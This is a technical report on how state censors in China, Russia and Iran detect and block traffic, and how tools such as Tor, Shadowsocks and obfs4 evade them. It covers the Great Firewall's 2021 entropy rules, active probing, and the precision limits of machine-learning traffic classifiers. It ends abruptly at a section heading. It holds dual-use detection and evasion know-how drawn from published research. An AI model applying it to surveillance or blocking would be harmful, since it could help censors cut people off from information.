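# AI and the contest between state censors and circumvention tools

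## How states block the internet and how people get round it

Internet censorship is the deliberate blocking or impairing of access to online material. Governments do it by ordering network operators to filter traffic or by placing their own filters inside the operators' networks. *On Russia's Early Introduction of QUIC SNI Censorship* (Heitmann, Niere and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of internet users who live with censorship at more than half. Here, "the censor" means the state body that decides what to block, together with its contractors and the operators that carry out its orders. People get round the blocks with circumvention tools: VPNs, encrypted proxies, and Tor, a network of relays built to hide who is talking to whom. Machine learning matters to both sides because encryption now hides most of what people read, so the censor has to guess from the features of the traffic that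 encryption leaves visible, and the tools' developers have to disguise those features.

### One request and the places to stop it

When someone opens a foreign news site on a phone, the phone sends the site's name to a DNS server, which returns the numerical IP address the phone needs to connect. Ordinary DNS queries are unencrypted, which lets filters along the route in China read each one and inject a forged reply with a wrong address if the name is on the blocklist. *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques* (Hall, Aaron and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that anyone abroad can run by sending queries to an unused address in China. A query for a harmless name gets no answer because no server is there, but a query for a banned name gets back an address, which only a filter can have sent. In Turkmenistan, according to *Measuring and Evading Turkmenistan's Internet Censorship* (2023),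 the forged reply is 127.0.0.1, the address a machine uses for itself, so the phone tries to connect to itself. Russia doesn't need to forge replies in transit because the law obliges providers to use a national DNS system. At least 13 services, including YouTube and WhatsApp, disappeared from that system in February 2026, according to *The Second War with Telegram* by the analysis site Re: Russia.

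The phone may still get the right address, perhaps from an encrypted DNS service. Every packet it then sends carries that address unencrypted, because routers need it, so the censor can drop the packets. This works against any protocol, but it is crude. Blocking one address can also block other sites that share it, and large services use thousands of addresses. Hall and colleagues estimate that a router's tables can hold a few thousand blocked addresses at most. Roskomnadzor, Russia's communications regulator, tried to block the messenger Telegram by IP address in 2018 and failed.

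Next the phone opens an encrypted connection with TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS. Its first message usually names the site in clear text, in a field called SNI, because one server may host many sites and has to choose the right certificate. China's national filtering system, the Great Firewall (GFW), reads this field and, if the name is on its blocklist, sends forged "reset" packets to both ends so that each closes the connection. QUIC, a newer protocol that can replace this arrangement, encrypts the first message, but with keys that anyone along the route can work out from the packet itself. Both China and Russia now decrypt it and read the name. Decrypting the message takes extra work, and *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China* reports that the GFW's QUIC filter becomes less effective under even moderate traffic. One TLS extension did conceal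 the name, but in 2020 China began to block every connection that used it.

Once the connection is up, the censor can use deep packet inspection (DPI) to examine the contents and pattern of packets, as well as their addresses. DPI can search unencrypted pages for keywords. Encrypted pages reveal less, but the list of encryption options in a program's first message often identifies the program. Encryption also leaves a connection's traffic shape visible, meaning the sizes, directions and timing of its packets. For example, the packets in a video stream differ in size from those in a page of text.

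The censor can also slow a connection down instead of cutting it. For about a week in early 2022, Russia limited Twitter to some 600 to 700 bytes per second, according to measurements from homes inside the country reported in *TSPU* (Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues, 2022). At that speed, a one-megabyte page takes around 25 minutes to load. Users can't easily tell milder throttling from a bad line, which is presumably one reason censors use it.

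### Where the filters sit

The Great Firewall (GFW) sits at the edge of China's network and in its backbone. *Large-scale Spatiotemporal Characterization of Inconsistencies in the World's Largest Firewall* (2014) placed most of the filtering about two hops (steps from router to router) inside the country. In *A Wall Behind A Wall*, Wu, Zohaib and colleagues (2025) located it more precisely along one route. From a server in Henan province, they sent packets containing a banned domain name and set each to expire after a fixed number of hops, raising the number until a forged reset came back. The GFW's resets came from hop 7, in China Unicom's backbone, and those of a second, provincial firewall came from hop 5. The GFW does not inspect traffic that stays within China, while the Henan firewall filters traffic leaving the province.

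Russia had thousands of privately owned internet providers and no comparable choke points, so a 2019 law required the providers to install state-supplied boxes, called TSPU, which Roskomnadzor controls centrally. Xue and colleagues found signs of these boxes in front of about a million of the four million Russian endpoints they tested, and roughly 70% of the boxes were within two hops of the endpoint. Cheaper computing also helped make this design possible. *TSPU*, the abstract of a talk at the security conference DEF CON, argues that processing cost so much when China built the GFW that filters had to sit deep in the network, where a few machines could cover many users.

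The two systems also handle packets differently. The GFW is mostly "on-path", meaning it inspects passing traffic from the side and cannot hold back the packet it is examining. The TSPU is "in-path", so traffic has to go through it and it can drop, alter or slow that traffic. With QUIC, for example, the TSPU drops the first packet containing a banned name, whereas the GFW lets that packet pass and cuts off the rest after a short delay, according to Heitmann and colleagues. But an in-path system has to keep up with all the traffic passing through it. The TSPU had a total capacity of 382 terabits per second in 2025, and industry sources cited by Re: Russia say that overload sometimes switches it into a bypass mode in which blocked services work again.

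### The same request through a proxy

Now the user turns on a circumvention tool. The phone encrypts its request and sends it to a proxy, a server abroad whose address is not on the blocklist. The proxy fetches the page and sends it back. A filter can no longer read the blocked site's name or address, so the censor has to find the proxy instead.

Encryption alone does not prevent that. Tor wrapped its traffic in TLS, yet China identified it by the unusual list of encryption methods that Tor's software offered, and Iran identified it by its certificates, which expired much sooner than those of commercial sites. *Network Traffic Obfuscation and Automated Internet Censorship* (Dixon, Ristenpart and Shrimpton, 2016) sorts the disguises that developers built in response into three types.

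Some circumvention tools, such as obfs4 and Shadowsocks, disguise their traffic by making it look random. They use fully encrypted protocols, in which every byte of every packet looks like noise, so a filter has no fixed pattern to match. This works as long as the censor blocks only what it recognises. But ordinary protocols begin with some readable structure, so a connection without any stands out, and a censor willing to block unfamiliar traffic can block it.

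Another way to get round blocking is to imitate a protocol that the censor allows. SkypeMorph made Tor traffic resemble a Skype call, and StegoTorus made it resemble web browsing. Both were very slow, but a worse problem was that an imitation has to copy all of the original's behaviour, including its errors and odd cases, because a censor can detect it from a single discrepancy. For instance, an imitation of web traffic might answer a page request with another page request, which a real web server would not do.

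The remaining approach is to send traffic through a real, allowed application instead of imitating one. The Tor add-on meek did this with "domain fronting". The SNI field named a popular site such as google.com, while the encrypted request inside named a different address hosted by the same cloud company, which passed the traffic on to Tor. To stop it, the censor would have had to block the popular site as well. But the method depended on the cloud companies, and those with the most useful domains reconfigured their systems to prevent it. *CensorLess* (Kang, Sheffey and colleagues, 2026) reports that it still works on some cloud services, including Amazon's Lambda.

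The most popular tunnels today, among them Trojan, VLESS and NaiveProxy, run inside ordinary TLS and copy how mainstream browsers set it up. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *obfsgen* why this leaves traffic shape as the main weakness for censors to attack. Censors can measure two differences without decrypting the traffic. The pauses between bursts of packets are longer than on a direct connection, because each exchange with the website has to make an extra trip between the proxy and the site. The first bursts after the TLS handshake also tend to be larger.

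In active probing, the censor's own machine connects to a suspected proxy to see whether it responds like one. For example, a filter in China might notice a Tor-like connection to an unfamiliar foreign server. Minutes later, the censor's machine contacts the same server and starts Tor's opening exchange. If the server completes the exchange, the censor blocks its address. Newer tools counter this by ignoring anyone who lacks a secret that real users receive in advance, or by sharing a server with an innocent service. Sources disagree on whether any state besides China uses active probing. Kang and colleagues call China the only known case, while Re: Russia cites a VPN developer's blog post that describes the same method in Russia. The developer may well be right, but a blog post is weaker evidence than captured probes.

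### Collateral damage and the classifier

Each of these methods can cause collateral damage, which means blocking traffic the censor wants to keep. The Henan firewall at one point blocked every address ending in .com.au, and with it a large part of Australia's commercial web. In March 2022 Russia dropped all QUIC connections to foreign servers, and later switched to a filter that looks for particular names. Circumvention tools that hide in TLS or in a big cloud service rely on the censor being unwilling to accept damage on that scale. They can fail when the censor does accept it. Around the anniversary of the Iranian revolution in February 2012, Iran used DPI to identify and disrupt TLS connections in general, most of which had nothing to do with circumvention. Dixon and colleagues note that this policy lasted only a short time, and they treat a censor's tolerance for collateral damage as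 a political matter that varies from month to month.

*A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (Wendzel, Volpert and colleagues, 2025) describes a common model of a censor's choice, in which the censor classifies the traffic, estimates the downsides of blocking it, then decides whether to block it. A classifier is any procedure that sorts flows, and a flow is all the packets of one connection between two machines. For example, the rule "block whatever offers Tor's list of encryption methods" is a classifier that a person wrote.

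A machine learning classifier learns its rule from examples. Engineers collect flows known to be proxy traffic and others known to be ordinary. They reduce each flow to a set of numbers called features, such as the size of the first burst or the pause before the first reply. The classifier turns these features into a score, for example between 0 and 1, and a training program adjusts it until proxy flows score high and ordinary flows score low. The classifier can then score flows that were not among the examples.

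The score by itself blocks nothing. Someone has to choose a threshold above which a flow counts as a proxy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test contains 1,000 proxy flows and 1,000 ordinary ones:

| Threshold | Proxy flows flagged | Ordinary flows flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 950 | 50 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 700 | 2 | 70% | 0.2% |

The classifier is the same in both rows. Raising the threshold spares 48 ordinary connections but lets 250 more proxies through, and which row is better depends on how much the censor minds each kind of mistake. On a real network, ordinary flows vastly outnumber proxy flows, so even 0.2% of them can be a large number. The censor can ease this trade-off by running a quick check on all traffic, then using slower analysis or an active probe only on the flows it flags. This fits the record of real blocking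 up to the mid-2010s, which Tschantz, Afroz and colleagues compared with research in *SoK*. They found that censors preferred simple passive checks and active probing to elaborate live analysis, and avoided methods that risked blocking allowed connections by mistake.

### How outsiders measure censorship

Censors rarely publish what they filter, so researchers learn about it mostly through experiments. The most direct method is to control a machine inside the country. For the Henan study, Wu and colleagues rented servers in seven Chinese cities and sent the opening messages of TLS connections for 10,000 popular domains to their own servers, which accepted connections but never replied. They also stopped both ends from sending resets, so any reset that arrived had come from a device in between.

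But censors may treat a rented server differently from a home connection. In Russia, Xue and colleagues found little or no censorship on data-centre machines but heavy censorship on all three of their home connections. Researchers tend to have few home connections to test from, because using strangers' connections would put those people at risk. Blocking also varies between providers in the same country. *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms* (2024), which tested more than 59,000 Russian DNS servers, found that the large provider TransTeleCom was blocking llama.meta.com, the site for Meta's AI models, while Rostelecom returned the correct address.

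Remote probing doesn't require a machine in the country. Researchers send banned domain names in from abroad and watch for interference, which works only if the filter reacts to incoming traffic. The GFW reacts to some of it. In the Henan study, it blocked about 479 of the 10,000 domains on connections leaving China but only 411 on connections coming in, where it let through google.com and nyt.com, among others. The Henan firewall never reacted to probes from outside. The TSPU generally ignores connections that begin abroad, so Xue and colleagues located it by sending fragmented packets, since it accepts a packet split into 45 fragments but discards one split into 46. This method shows where a TSPU box is but not what it blocks, and it misses boxes that receive only outgoing traffic.

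Volunteers within a country can detect some blocking that remote platforms miss. OONI, a project that collects censorship tests from such volunteers, recorded anomalies in over 70% of its Russian tests of play.google.com, a block that remote platforms could not detect. Its coverage depends on who is willing to run the tests, and Xue and colleagues chose not to recruit volunteers in 2022 because the volunteers would have had to send forbidden traffic in wartime. Users' complaints on forums are less systematic but often faster, and they led researchers to the Henan firewall. Russian-language forums also discussed Russia's change to name-based QUIC filtering, which Heitmann and colleagues say went largely unnoticed elsewhere for three years.

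Researchers can tap an internet provider's or university's network to learn what ordinary traffic looks like and how much of it a given rule would catch. The Henan firewall, for example, blocks only packets whose TCP header (the control information at the front) is exactly 20 bytes long. In an hour of traffic at an American university, Wu and colleagues found that 19% of TLS packets met that condition, which suggests that the firewall misses around four-fifths of its targets. The estimate assumes that people in Henan generate traffic like American students do. For *obfsgen*, Wu, Du and colleagues recorded 45.5 million connections at a campus gateway over 33 days, and they state that "normal" differs from one network to another.

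Leaked documents can reveal things that network probes cannot, such as a blocklist or a product's source code, but they may not match what the filtering equipment does. Xue and colleagues drew 10,000 recent entries from a leaked copy of Russia's official blocklist and found that the TSPU blocked 9,655 of them at all three providers they tested. It also blocked Google services and news sites that were not on the list. The 2025 leak from Geedge, a company that sells filtering systems to several governments, included code for censoring QUIC, but the code does not show which customers have switched it on.

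## What measurements show about each side's moves

Most of the evidence on how censors and circumvention tools adapt to each other comes from China, whose censors target the tools themselves as well as the sites people use them to reach. In *Blocking Circumvention Technologies*, Batke and Edelson write that blocking the tools became a priority around 2010. Tor has the longest record of any tool because its developers discuss blocking in public.

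### Tor's unlisted relays and the first active probes

The GFW blocked Tor's website in 2008 and, in late 2009, the relays whose addresses Tor publishes. Tor's developers had expected this and had prepared "bridges", unlisted relays whose addresses users get a few at a time from a web page or by email. The censors then collected bridge addresses through the same web page and email service, and blocked those too. Tschantz and colleagues pieced this history together from Tor's blog and bug reports.

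Privately shared Tor bridges kept working in China until October 2011, when a user reported that they failed within minutes of a connection from there. Winter and Lindskog (2012), in *How the Great Firewall of China is Blocking Tor*, reproduced this with their own bridge in Singapore and a rented server in China. Every 9 to 14 minutes for 17 days, their program sent only Tor's opening TLS message, which has an unusual list of encryption methods. The bridge received 3,295 scans from Chinese addresses. When a scanner managed to start a Tor session, the firewall blocked the bridge's address and port (the number that identifies one service on a machine). The scans came in batches every 15 minutes, so the firewall was probably queuing suspected bridges. About half the scans came from a single address, but nearly all the others came from addresses that appeared only once, so a bridge couldn't protect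 itself by refusing known scanners.

If the opening message arrived in pieces, the detector did not put them back together, and no scan followed. Winter and Lindskog wrote a tool that ran on bridges and made the user's computer split the message, so users had nothing to install.

Tor's more general response was to wrap its traffic in another layer of encryption. The first wrapper, obfs2, sent a key followed by data encrypted with it, so a filter that knew the format could read the key and decrypt the data. Probes for obfs2 began in January 2013. Its successor, obfs3, used a key exchange that doesn't reveal the key to an observer, and probes for it began that July.

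In *Examining How the Great Firewall Discovers Hidden Circumvention Servers* (2015), Ensafi, Fifield and colleagues measured how well the probing worked. They made one server in France look like some 600 bridges and connected to each from China. The 15-minute queue was gone, and 56% of the probes arrived in under a second. Across all their data, the probes came from 16,083 addresses, but shared patterns in the packets' timestamps suggested that only a few processes controlled them.

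In a separate test over about three months, clients on two Chinese networks tried to reach six bridges abroad. Plain Tor connected in 12% of attempts on the academic network and 2% on China Unicom, but obfs2 and obfs3 connected in 86% to 98% of attempts. The GFW had working probes for both of these protocols but mostly failed to block them, which is a reason not to judge a censor's abilities by its techniques alone.

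Two newer wrappers, ScrambleSuit and obfs4, resist probing by requiring a secret. The obfs4 specification dates from May 2014. The first report that China could identify such protocols by passive observation alone came in November 2021.

Censors were sometimes slow to block even easy targets. Anyone can read the addresses of Tor Browser's default bridges from the software. *Detecting Censor Detection* (2017) tested these bridges from China every 20 minutes and found that the GFW blocked six successive batches 7, 2, 18, 10, 35 and 6 days after release. In one batch, it did not block two of the bridges until much later. By contrast, the GFW blocked the website and server list of VPN Gate, a volunteer VPN network, three days after its launch in March 2013, when the network already had more than 5,000 users in China. Tschantz and colleagues found Iran's responses just as uneven. In 2013 Iran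 took about two months to disrupt the tools that people had adopted after it blocked most VPNs. But when Tor replaced one telltale certificate lifetime with another fixed value, Iran took about a year and a half to notice.

### Shadowsocks and the replayed packets

Shadowsocks was popular in China by 2015. Users began reporting blocked servers in October 2017, often around political congresses, but a research team that tested Shadowsocks daily during those months saw no blocking. Reports of blocking became frequent from May 2019.

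For *How China Detects and Blocks Shadowsocks* (2020), Alice, Bob and colleagues ran their own clients in China and servers abroad for four months. They recorded 51,837 probes from 12,300 addresses. A control server that they never contacted received none, so the Great Firewall was probing in response to traffic, not scanning the internet at large.

They then replaced Shadowsocks with a program that sent random bytes, and found that a single packet was enough to attract probes. The packet's length and entropy both affected whether it did. Nearly all the packets that drew probes were between 160 and 700 bytes long. Entropy measures how evenly a packet uses the possible byte values, and is close to 8 bits per byte for long random data and much lower for text. Packets with an entropy of 7.2 were almost four times as likely to draw a probe as packets with an entropy of 3.0.

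Many of the probes were copies of a user's own first packet, sometimes with a few bytes changed. The quickest copy was sent 0.28 seconds after the original and the slowest 570 hours after. Other probes were random bytes of carefully chosen lengths. A prober without the password can't use a Shadowsocks server, but it can observe how the server reacts to bad messages. In one common configuration, older servers waited for more data after a bad message of up to 50 bytes and cut the connection at 51. A few probes on either side of that boundary would reveal the server. The GFW also probed in stages, sending some kinds of altered copy only to servers that had answered simpler copies.

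Shadowsocks developers made their servers ignore repeated packets and wait silently after every bad message. After that, users in China could run Shadowsocks without being blocked for about 14 months, from September 2020 until November 2021.

### The 2021 rule against random-looking traffic

On 6 November 2021, two days before a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee, users in China reported that their servers for Shadowsocks and a similar protocol, VMess, had stopped working. In an early write-up, Anonymous, Bock and colleagues describe a script that fetched a test page through Shadowsocks every five seconds. The connection kept failing and recovering.

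Wu, Sippe and colleagues worked out what triggers the blocking in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* (2023). From rented servers in Beijing, they connected to machines in San Francisco that accepted every connection and never replied. Each test opened a connection, sent one chosen packet and closed the connection. If the packet triggered the filter, the firewall dropped everything from that client to that port for up to three minutes, so the researchers took five failed connections in a row as a sign of blocking. Blocking was partly random, so they called a packet harmless only after 25 successful connections. They ran these tests for six months and repeated them in February 2023 with the same results.

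The GFW turned out to have no definition of a proxy. It looked at the first data packet from the client and let the connection continue if the packet met any one of these conditions:

1. On average, at most 3.4 or at least 4.6 of the eight bits in each byte are ones.
2. The first six bytes are all printable characters, meaning the letters, digits, punctuation and spaces of plain English text.
3. More than half of all the bytes are printable.
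4. More than 20 printable bytes occur in a row.
5. The packet begins like TLS (three particular bytes) or like HTTP (GET, PUT, POST or HEAD, then a space).

Anything else could be blocked. The researchers found the first condition by sending packets that repeated a single byte value 100 times. Of the 256 possible values, 40 triggered a block, and all 40 had exactly four ones among their eight bits. Packets that alternated a byte containing seven ones with a byte containing one were also blocked, though neither byte triggered the filter alone, so the filter had to be averaging the number of ones per byte across the packet. Seventy byte values have four ones, and the 30 that had passed were all printable characters, which led the researchers to the conditions about text.

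Six bytes are enough to show the test at work:

| Content | Bytes (hexadecimal) | Ones in each byte | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49 fa e3 91 5c 83 | 3, 6, 5, 3, 4, 3 | 24 ÷ 6 = 4.0 | Meets no condition: liable to blocking |
| "Hello!" | 48 65 6c 6c 6f 21 | 2, 4, 4, 4, 6, 2 | 22 ÷ 6 = 3.67 | Fails condition 1, meets condition 2: passes |

Ordinary text can thus fail the bit count, so the filter needs separate conditions for it. The bit count mainly exempts binary protocols that contain many zeros. Chrome's opening TLS message, for example, averages only 1.56 ones per byte. Random data seldom passes the bit count. A random 50-byte packet has 400 bits and averages 200 ones, with a standard deviation of 10. The thresholds are 30 ones above and below that average, so only about three such packets in 1,000 fall outside them.

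The filter did not join packets together, so a first packet consisting of one printable character exempted the whole connection. Chinese text was not exempt in either of the two common encodings that the researchers tried. The filter also did not inspect UDP, the transport that QUIC uses, so some Shadowsocks users could make video calls but couldn't load most websites. In over 99% of tests, the censor blocked the connection without sending an active probe first.

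### How the GFW limited the damage

To see where the filter applied, Wu and colleagues sent random data from Beijing to a sample of addresses across the internet. Of the 5.5 million that gave clear results, 98% were unaffected. Most of the rest belonged to hosting companies that rent out the kind of cheap servers people use for proxies, including Digital Ocean, Linode and parts of Amazon. Large content networks such as Akamai and Cloudflare were largely exempt.

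Even within the affected ranges, each suspicious connection had only a 26.3% chance of triggering a block. This sampling reduces the censor's accuracy against proxies only slightly, because proxy users open many connections. Someone who opens ten has about a 95% chance of triggering at least one block (1 − 0.737¹⁰), which then stops the connections that follow. The censor may sample to save computing power or to spare innocent traffic. Sampling usually spares a one-off connection, but an innocent program that keeps sending random-looking first packets will soon trigger a block too.

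The researchers estimated the false positive rate by applying the inferred rules, without blocking anything, to 1.7 billion connections at the University of Colorado Boulder. The rules would have blocked 0.6% of them. Some of those connections could have been real proxies, but the same opening bytes recurred far too often for random data. One six-byte sequence accounted for 5% of the flagged connections, which points to ordinary protocols that the researchers couldn't identify. To check the rules, they took 442,928 different openings from this traffic that the rules would block, filled each out with random bytes and sent them through the real GFW. The GFW let only one through, which revealed an extra TLS pattern for the fifth condition.

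The 0.6% figure is an estimate for American campus traffic with the filter applied everywhere and to every connection. The GFW does neither, so its collateral damage is probably much lower. No outsider has measured it on Chinese traffic.

Without such a filter, blocking cloud addresses can disrupt unrelated services, as Russia's attempt to block Telegram showed. In April 2018 a Moscow court ordered the block after Telegram refused to give the security service its encryption keys. Telegram moved its service among addresses at Amazon and Google, and Roskomnadzor blocked those companies' ranges in bulk, more than 15 million addresses at the peak. Online shops, games and office software that used the same clouds stopped working, while most people could still use Telegram. Roskomnadzor lifted the ban in June 2020. The Chinese filter covers some of the same cloud ranges, but it doesn't block a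 shop there that uses TLS, because it exempts traffic with those opening bytes. Russia had no comparable way to sort traffic nationwide in 2018, and its law requiring TSPU boxes followed a year later.

### The fixes, and how long they lasted

Once the researchers knew the conditions, they could make proxy traffic meet one of them. On 13 January 2022, about ten weeks after the blocking began, they suggested that developers make the first few bytes of a Shadowsocks connection, which are normally random, either printable characters or an imitation of the start of TLS. This required a small change to the user's software and none to the server. Three projects had added the change by the next day.

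Wu and colleagues called this a stopgap, since the censor could defeat it by skipping the first few bytes. They designed a sturdier method, which some tools adopted from October 2022. The software adds enough ones or zeros to an encrypted packet to push its average outside the forbidden range, then shuffles all the bits in an order that only the sender and receiver know. The packet grows by at most about 17.6%.

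Both fixes still worked in February 2023, when the stopgap had lasted 13 months. The number of servers that share statistics and run Outline, a popular Shadowsocks tool, had doubled. One provider said its service in Iran had gone from completely blocked to 850,000 daily users after it switched on Outline's version of the fix. The researchers had not studied Iran's filter, so they couldn't say why the fix worked there.

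### TLS tools, QUIC and provincial filters

The fifth condition made TLS an obvious choice for circumvention tools, because a proxy that really used TLS would pass the 2021 filter. But from 3 October 2022, more than 100 users in China reported blocks on TLS-based servers, according to GFW Report's *Large scale blocking of TLS-based censorship circumvention tools in China* (2022). The affected tools included Trojan, Xray and VLESS. The GFW first blocked the server's port, and if the user switched ports, it might then block the whole address. The trade site TechCentral.ie (2022) noted that the blocks came a week before an expected reshuffle of the party's leadership.

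Nobody has shown how the GFW recognised these servers. Lantern, which develops a circumvention tool, says in its summary that the censors did not put the servers' domain names on blocklists, and that browsers could in some cases still reach a port that circumvention tools could not. That suggests the filter was recognising something in the tools' traffic. GFW Report also received no complaints about NaiveProxy, which uses Chrome's networking code and so opens a TLS connection just as Chrome does. Either a hand-written list of suspicious opening messages or a classifier trained to recognise the tools would explain both observations. NaiveProxy may also have had too few users for any blocking to be reported. This evidence comes from user reports, not from a controlled experiment like the one on the 2021 filter.

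Wu and colleagues pointed out that tools could also avoid the 2021 filter by switching to UDP or QUIC, but warned that the censor could extend its filtering to those protocols. In April 2024 the GFW began to block QUIC connections by site name, using the decryption described earlier. This blocking targets forbidden sites and does not by itself identify a proxy whose name is not on a blocklist.

The Henan firewall added another layer of blocking by domain name. During the measurements it blocked 4.2 million domains, more than five times the GFW's total, largely because of blanket rules like the one against .com.au. Despite this wider blocklist, the researchers found flaws in how the firewall read packets, and several circumvention tools now include ways to exploit them.

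### Which moves needed machine learning

Tschantz and colleagues, whose 2016 comparison found that real censors kept to simple methods, also found that censors targeted the first packets of a connection and the ways users find a proxy. Researchers more often studied attacks that require watching a connection in use, for example by comparing its packet sizes with those of a real Skype call. Some people had suggested that the GFW used machine learning, but Tschantz and colleagues knew of no rigorous study that supported this.

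Later measurements supported much of that finding. The 2021 filter read one packet at the start of a connection and did some counting. It covered only certain hosting companies and a quarter of connections, which also fits the earlier conclusion that censors care more about avoiding false positives than catching every proxy.

But the gap between academic attacks and censors' practice has narrowed. Tschantz and colleagues listed entropy and packet size among the features that concerned academics more than censors, but by 2019 the GFW was using both entropy and length to choose which servers to probe. In 2015, researchers had published a test for obfs4 based on the same two features. Censors may therefore later adopt attacks that now seem purely academic, which matters for later research on the traffic shape of TLS proxies. The 2021 filter also departed from earlier practice by blocking traffic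 it could not identify.

None of the moves that researchers have reconstructed in detail needed machine learning. An engineer could write rules by hand to look for Tor's encryption list, replay a packet, count the 1 bits in a packet or compare a name with a blocklist. The selection of suspected Shadowsocks connections for probing in 2019 is less clear-cut. The chance of a probe rose gradually with a packet's entropy and varied with its length, as it might if a trained model were scoring packets, but a simple table of probabilities would produce the same pattern. The method behind the October 2022 blocking remains unknown.

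Experiments from outside are also limited here, because they can recover a threshold such as 3.4 ones per byte but not how it was chosen. Engineers may have picked the number by eye, or a program may have fitted it to millions of recorded connections. Either way, the filter that stopped most fully encrypted tools from working in 2021 needed only five short conditions, because the tools' traffic still differed from other traffic in a way that simple counting could detect.

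## Why rare proxy traffic is hard to pick out

If the GFW had applied its 2021 filter to every connection, it would have blocked an estimated 0.6% of ordinary traffic. On a network where far fewer than 0.6% of connections go to proxies, most of the connections the filter blocked would be ordinary traffic. The same arithmetic applies to any classifier, whether an engineer wrote its rules or a program learned them.

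### From error rates to precision

A censor that blocks flagged flows needs to know the classifier's precision, the share of flagged flows that really are circumvention. Precision depends on the true positive rate (TPR), the false positive rate (FPR) and the base rate *b*, which is the share of all flows that are circumvention:

precision = (TPR × *b*) ÷ (TPR × *b* + FPR × (1 − *b*))

Suppose 10 million flows cross a network in a day and 1 in 10,000 is proxy traffic, which makes 1,000 proxy flows and 9,999,000 ordinary ones. A classifier that catches 90% of proxy flows and has a false positive rate of 1% would flag 900 proxy flows and 99,990 ordinary ones. Its precision, the share of flagged flows that are proxies, would be 900 ÷ 100,890, or 0.9%. A censor that blocked every flagged flow would cut off about 111 ordinary connections for each proxy connection. Lowering the false positive rate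 to 0.01% would reduce the number of ordinary flows flagged to about 1,000 and raise precision to 47%. Reaching 90% precision would require a false positive rate of about 0.001%.

A better TPR hardly helps. Catching all 1,000 proxy flows in the first case would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1%. The base rate matters as much as the FPR, as these results for a TPR of 90% show:

| FPR | 1 flow in 100 is circumvention | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
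|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 47% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 47% |

A tool therefore becomes easier to block accurately as it becomes popular. If a government banned a major messenger and circumvention grew from 1 flow in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the crude classifier in the top row would go from almost always wrong when it flagged a flow to right about half the time.

### What a single flow gives away

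In *Seeing through Network-Protocol Obfuscation*, Wang, Dyer and colleagues (2015) measured how often tests for Tor's disguises wrongly flagged ordinary traffic, using about 14 million TCP flows from a university. Their best test for obfs4, based on the entropy and length of the first packet, caught every obfs4 flow and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the ordinary ones. They also trained decision trees, which classify a flow through a short series of yes-or-no questions about its features. They recognised the base-rate problem. If one flow in a billion were disguised and the false-positive rate were 1%, only about one flag in 10 million would be correct.

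In *On Precisely Detecting Censorship Circumvention in Real-World Networks* (2024), Wails, Sullivan and colleagues retested the decision trees on newer traffic. Over two weeks in 2022, they recorded statistics on 54 million ordinary flows from a university's Wi-Fi to about 600,000 destinations, counting each port of an address separately. Eight of their own machines on the same Wi-Fi loaded popular websites through Tor, so the proxy flows met the same network conditions as the ordinary ones. No destination appeared in both the training data and the test data.

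A decision tree that used entropy and packet sizes caught 98% of obfs4 flows and wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary ones. Its precision, the share of flagged flows that really were obfs4, was 97% when the two kinds were equally common but only 3% when there were 1,000 ordinary flows for every proxy flow. The tree did worst on the rarest ports, where it wrongly flagged 13% of ordinary flows. Those ports matter most because developers designed obfs4 to hide among unusual protocols.

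Wails and colleagues then tuned the tree by hand to the specific behavior of obfs4. The tuned tree kept its precision at base rates about a thousand times lower, but it caught only 47% of obfs4 flows. When they altered obfs4 so that its packets looked less random and differed from server to server, the tuned tree caught none.

Deep learning did better. The researchers adapted a convolutional neural network, which learns recurring patterns, from one that others had built to guess which website a Tor user was visiting. The network used only packet sizes and directions. obfs4 tends to send a run of full-size packets and then one of random size, and the network could learn this pattern without anyone describing it. It detected nearly every obfs4 flow and wrongly flagged 0.29% of ordinary TCP flows, a tenth of the tree's rate. After training on the altered obfs4, it detected that too, with a false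 positive rate of 0.07%. Wails and colleagues estimate that 50 graphics cards, costing about $250,000, could classify every flow on a busy backbone link, so cost would not deter a large censor.

But the network's precision on standard obfs4 was 26% at 1,000 ordinary flows per proxy flow, and at 10,000 the formula gives about 3%. This probably isn't the limit, since the researchers trained each classifier on 3,000 flows to match the earlier work and expect that more data might help. A newer classifier would have the same problem. Lantern's *ML / statistical classifier*, an index of research findings, lists a 2026 system called AEGIS with a true positive rate of 99.5% and a false positive rate of 0.21% on a test set that included VLESS traffic. If 1 flow in 10,000 were circumvention, AEGIS's precision would be about 4%.

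### Judging a server by many flows

People who use a proxy connect to the same address again and again, so the censor can count the flagged flows to each server and block only servers that are flagged repeatedly, instead of deciding from a single flow.

Take the crude classifier again, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, and suppose the censor flags a server when the classifier has flagged at least 8 of 10 flows to it. If the errors on different flows are independent, the chance of flagging a real proxy is

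45 × 0.9⁸ × 0.1² + 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 + 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 93%

where 45 is the number of ways to choose 8 flows out of 10, and 10 the number of ways to choose 9. For an innocent server, 0.01 takes the place of 0.9 and 0.99 the place of 0.1. The result is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, or one server in 200 trillion. A classifier that was nearly useless on single flows becomes almost perfect on servers.

Wails and colleagues built a version of this. For each address and port, their program counts the flows it has seen and the flows the neural network has flagged. It makes no decision until it has seen a set number of flows. Then it flags the server if the flagged share is at least halfway between the FPR and the TPR, which in practice means about half. The number of flows to wait for comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent trials is likely to stray from its expected value:

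flows needed = ln(4 ÷ α²) ÷ (TPR − FPR)²

Here α is the chance of error that the censor will accept. If α is one in a million and the network performs as it did in a preliminary test (a TPR of 96% and an FPR of 0.05%), the censor needs 32 flows. With a poor classifier that has a TPR of 25% and an FPR of 1.6%, it would need 530. The two counters take up only 14 bits per server.

The test data contained 410,911 destinations. When the program classified each one from a single flow, it wrongly flagged more than 1,000. With 20 flows per destination, it wrongly flagged about one, and with 38 it wrongly flagged none. It also found all 15 of the researchers' own proxies.

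Those proxies were unusually easy targets, because some 83,000 obfs4 flows went to just eight of them. A proxy that only one family uses would take longer to reach 32 flows, and until then the program would take no action against it. Wails and colleagues think a censor would accept that, since it could still block the busiest proxies.

### When the errors cluster

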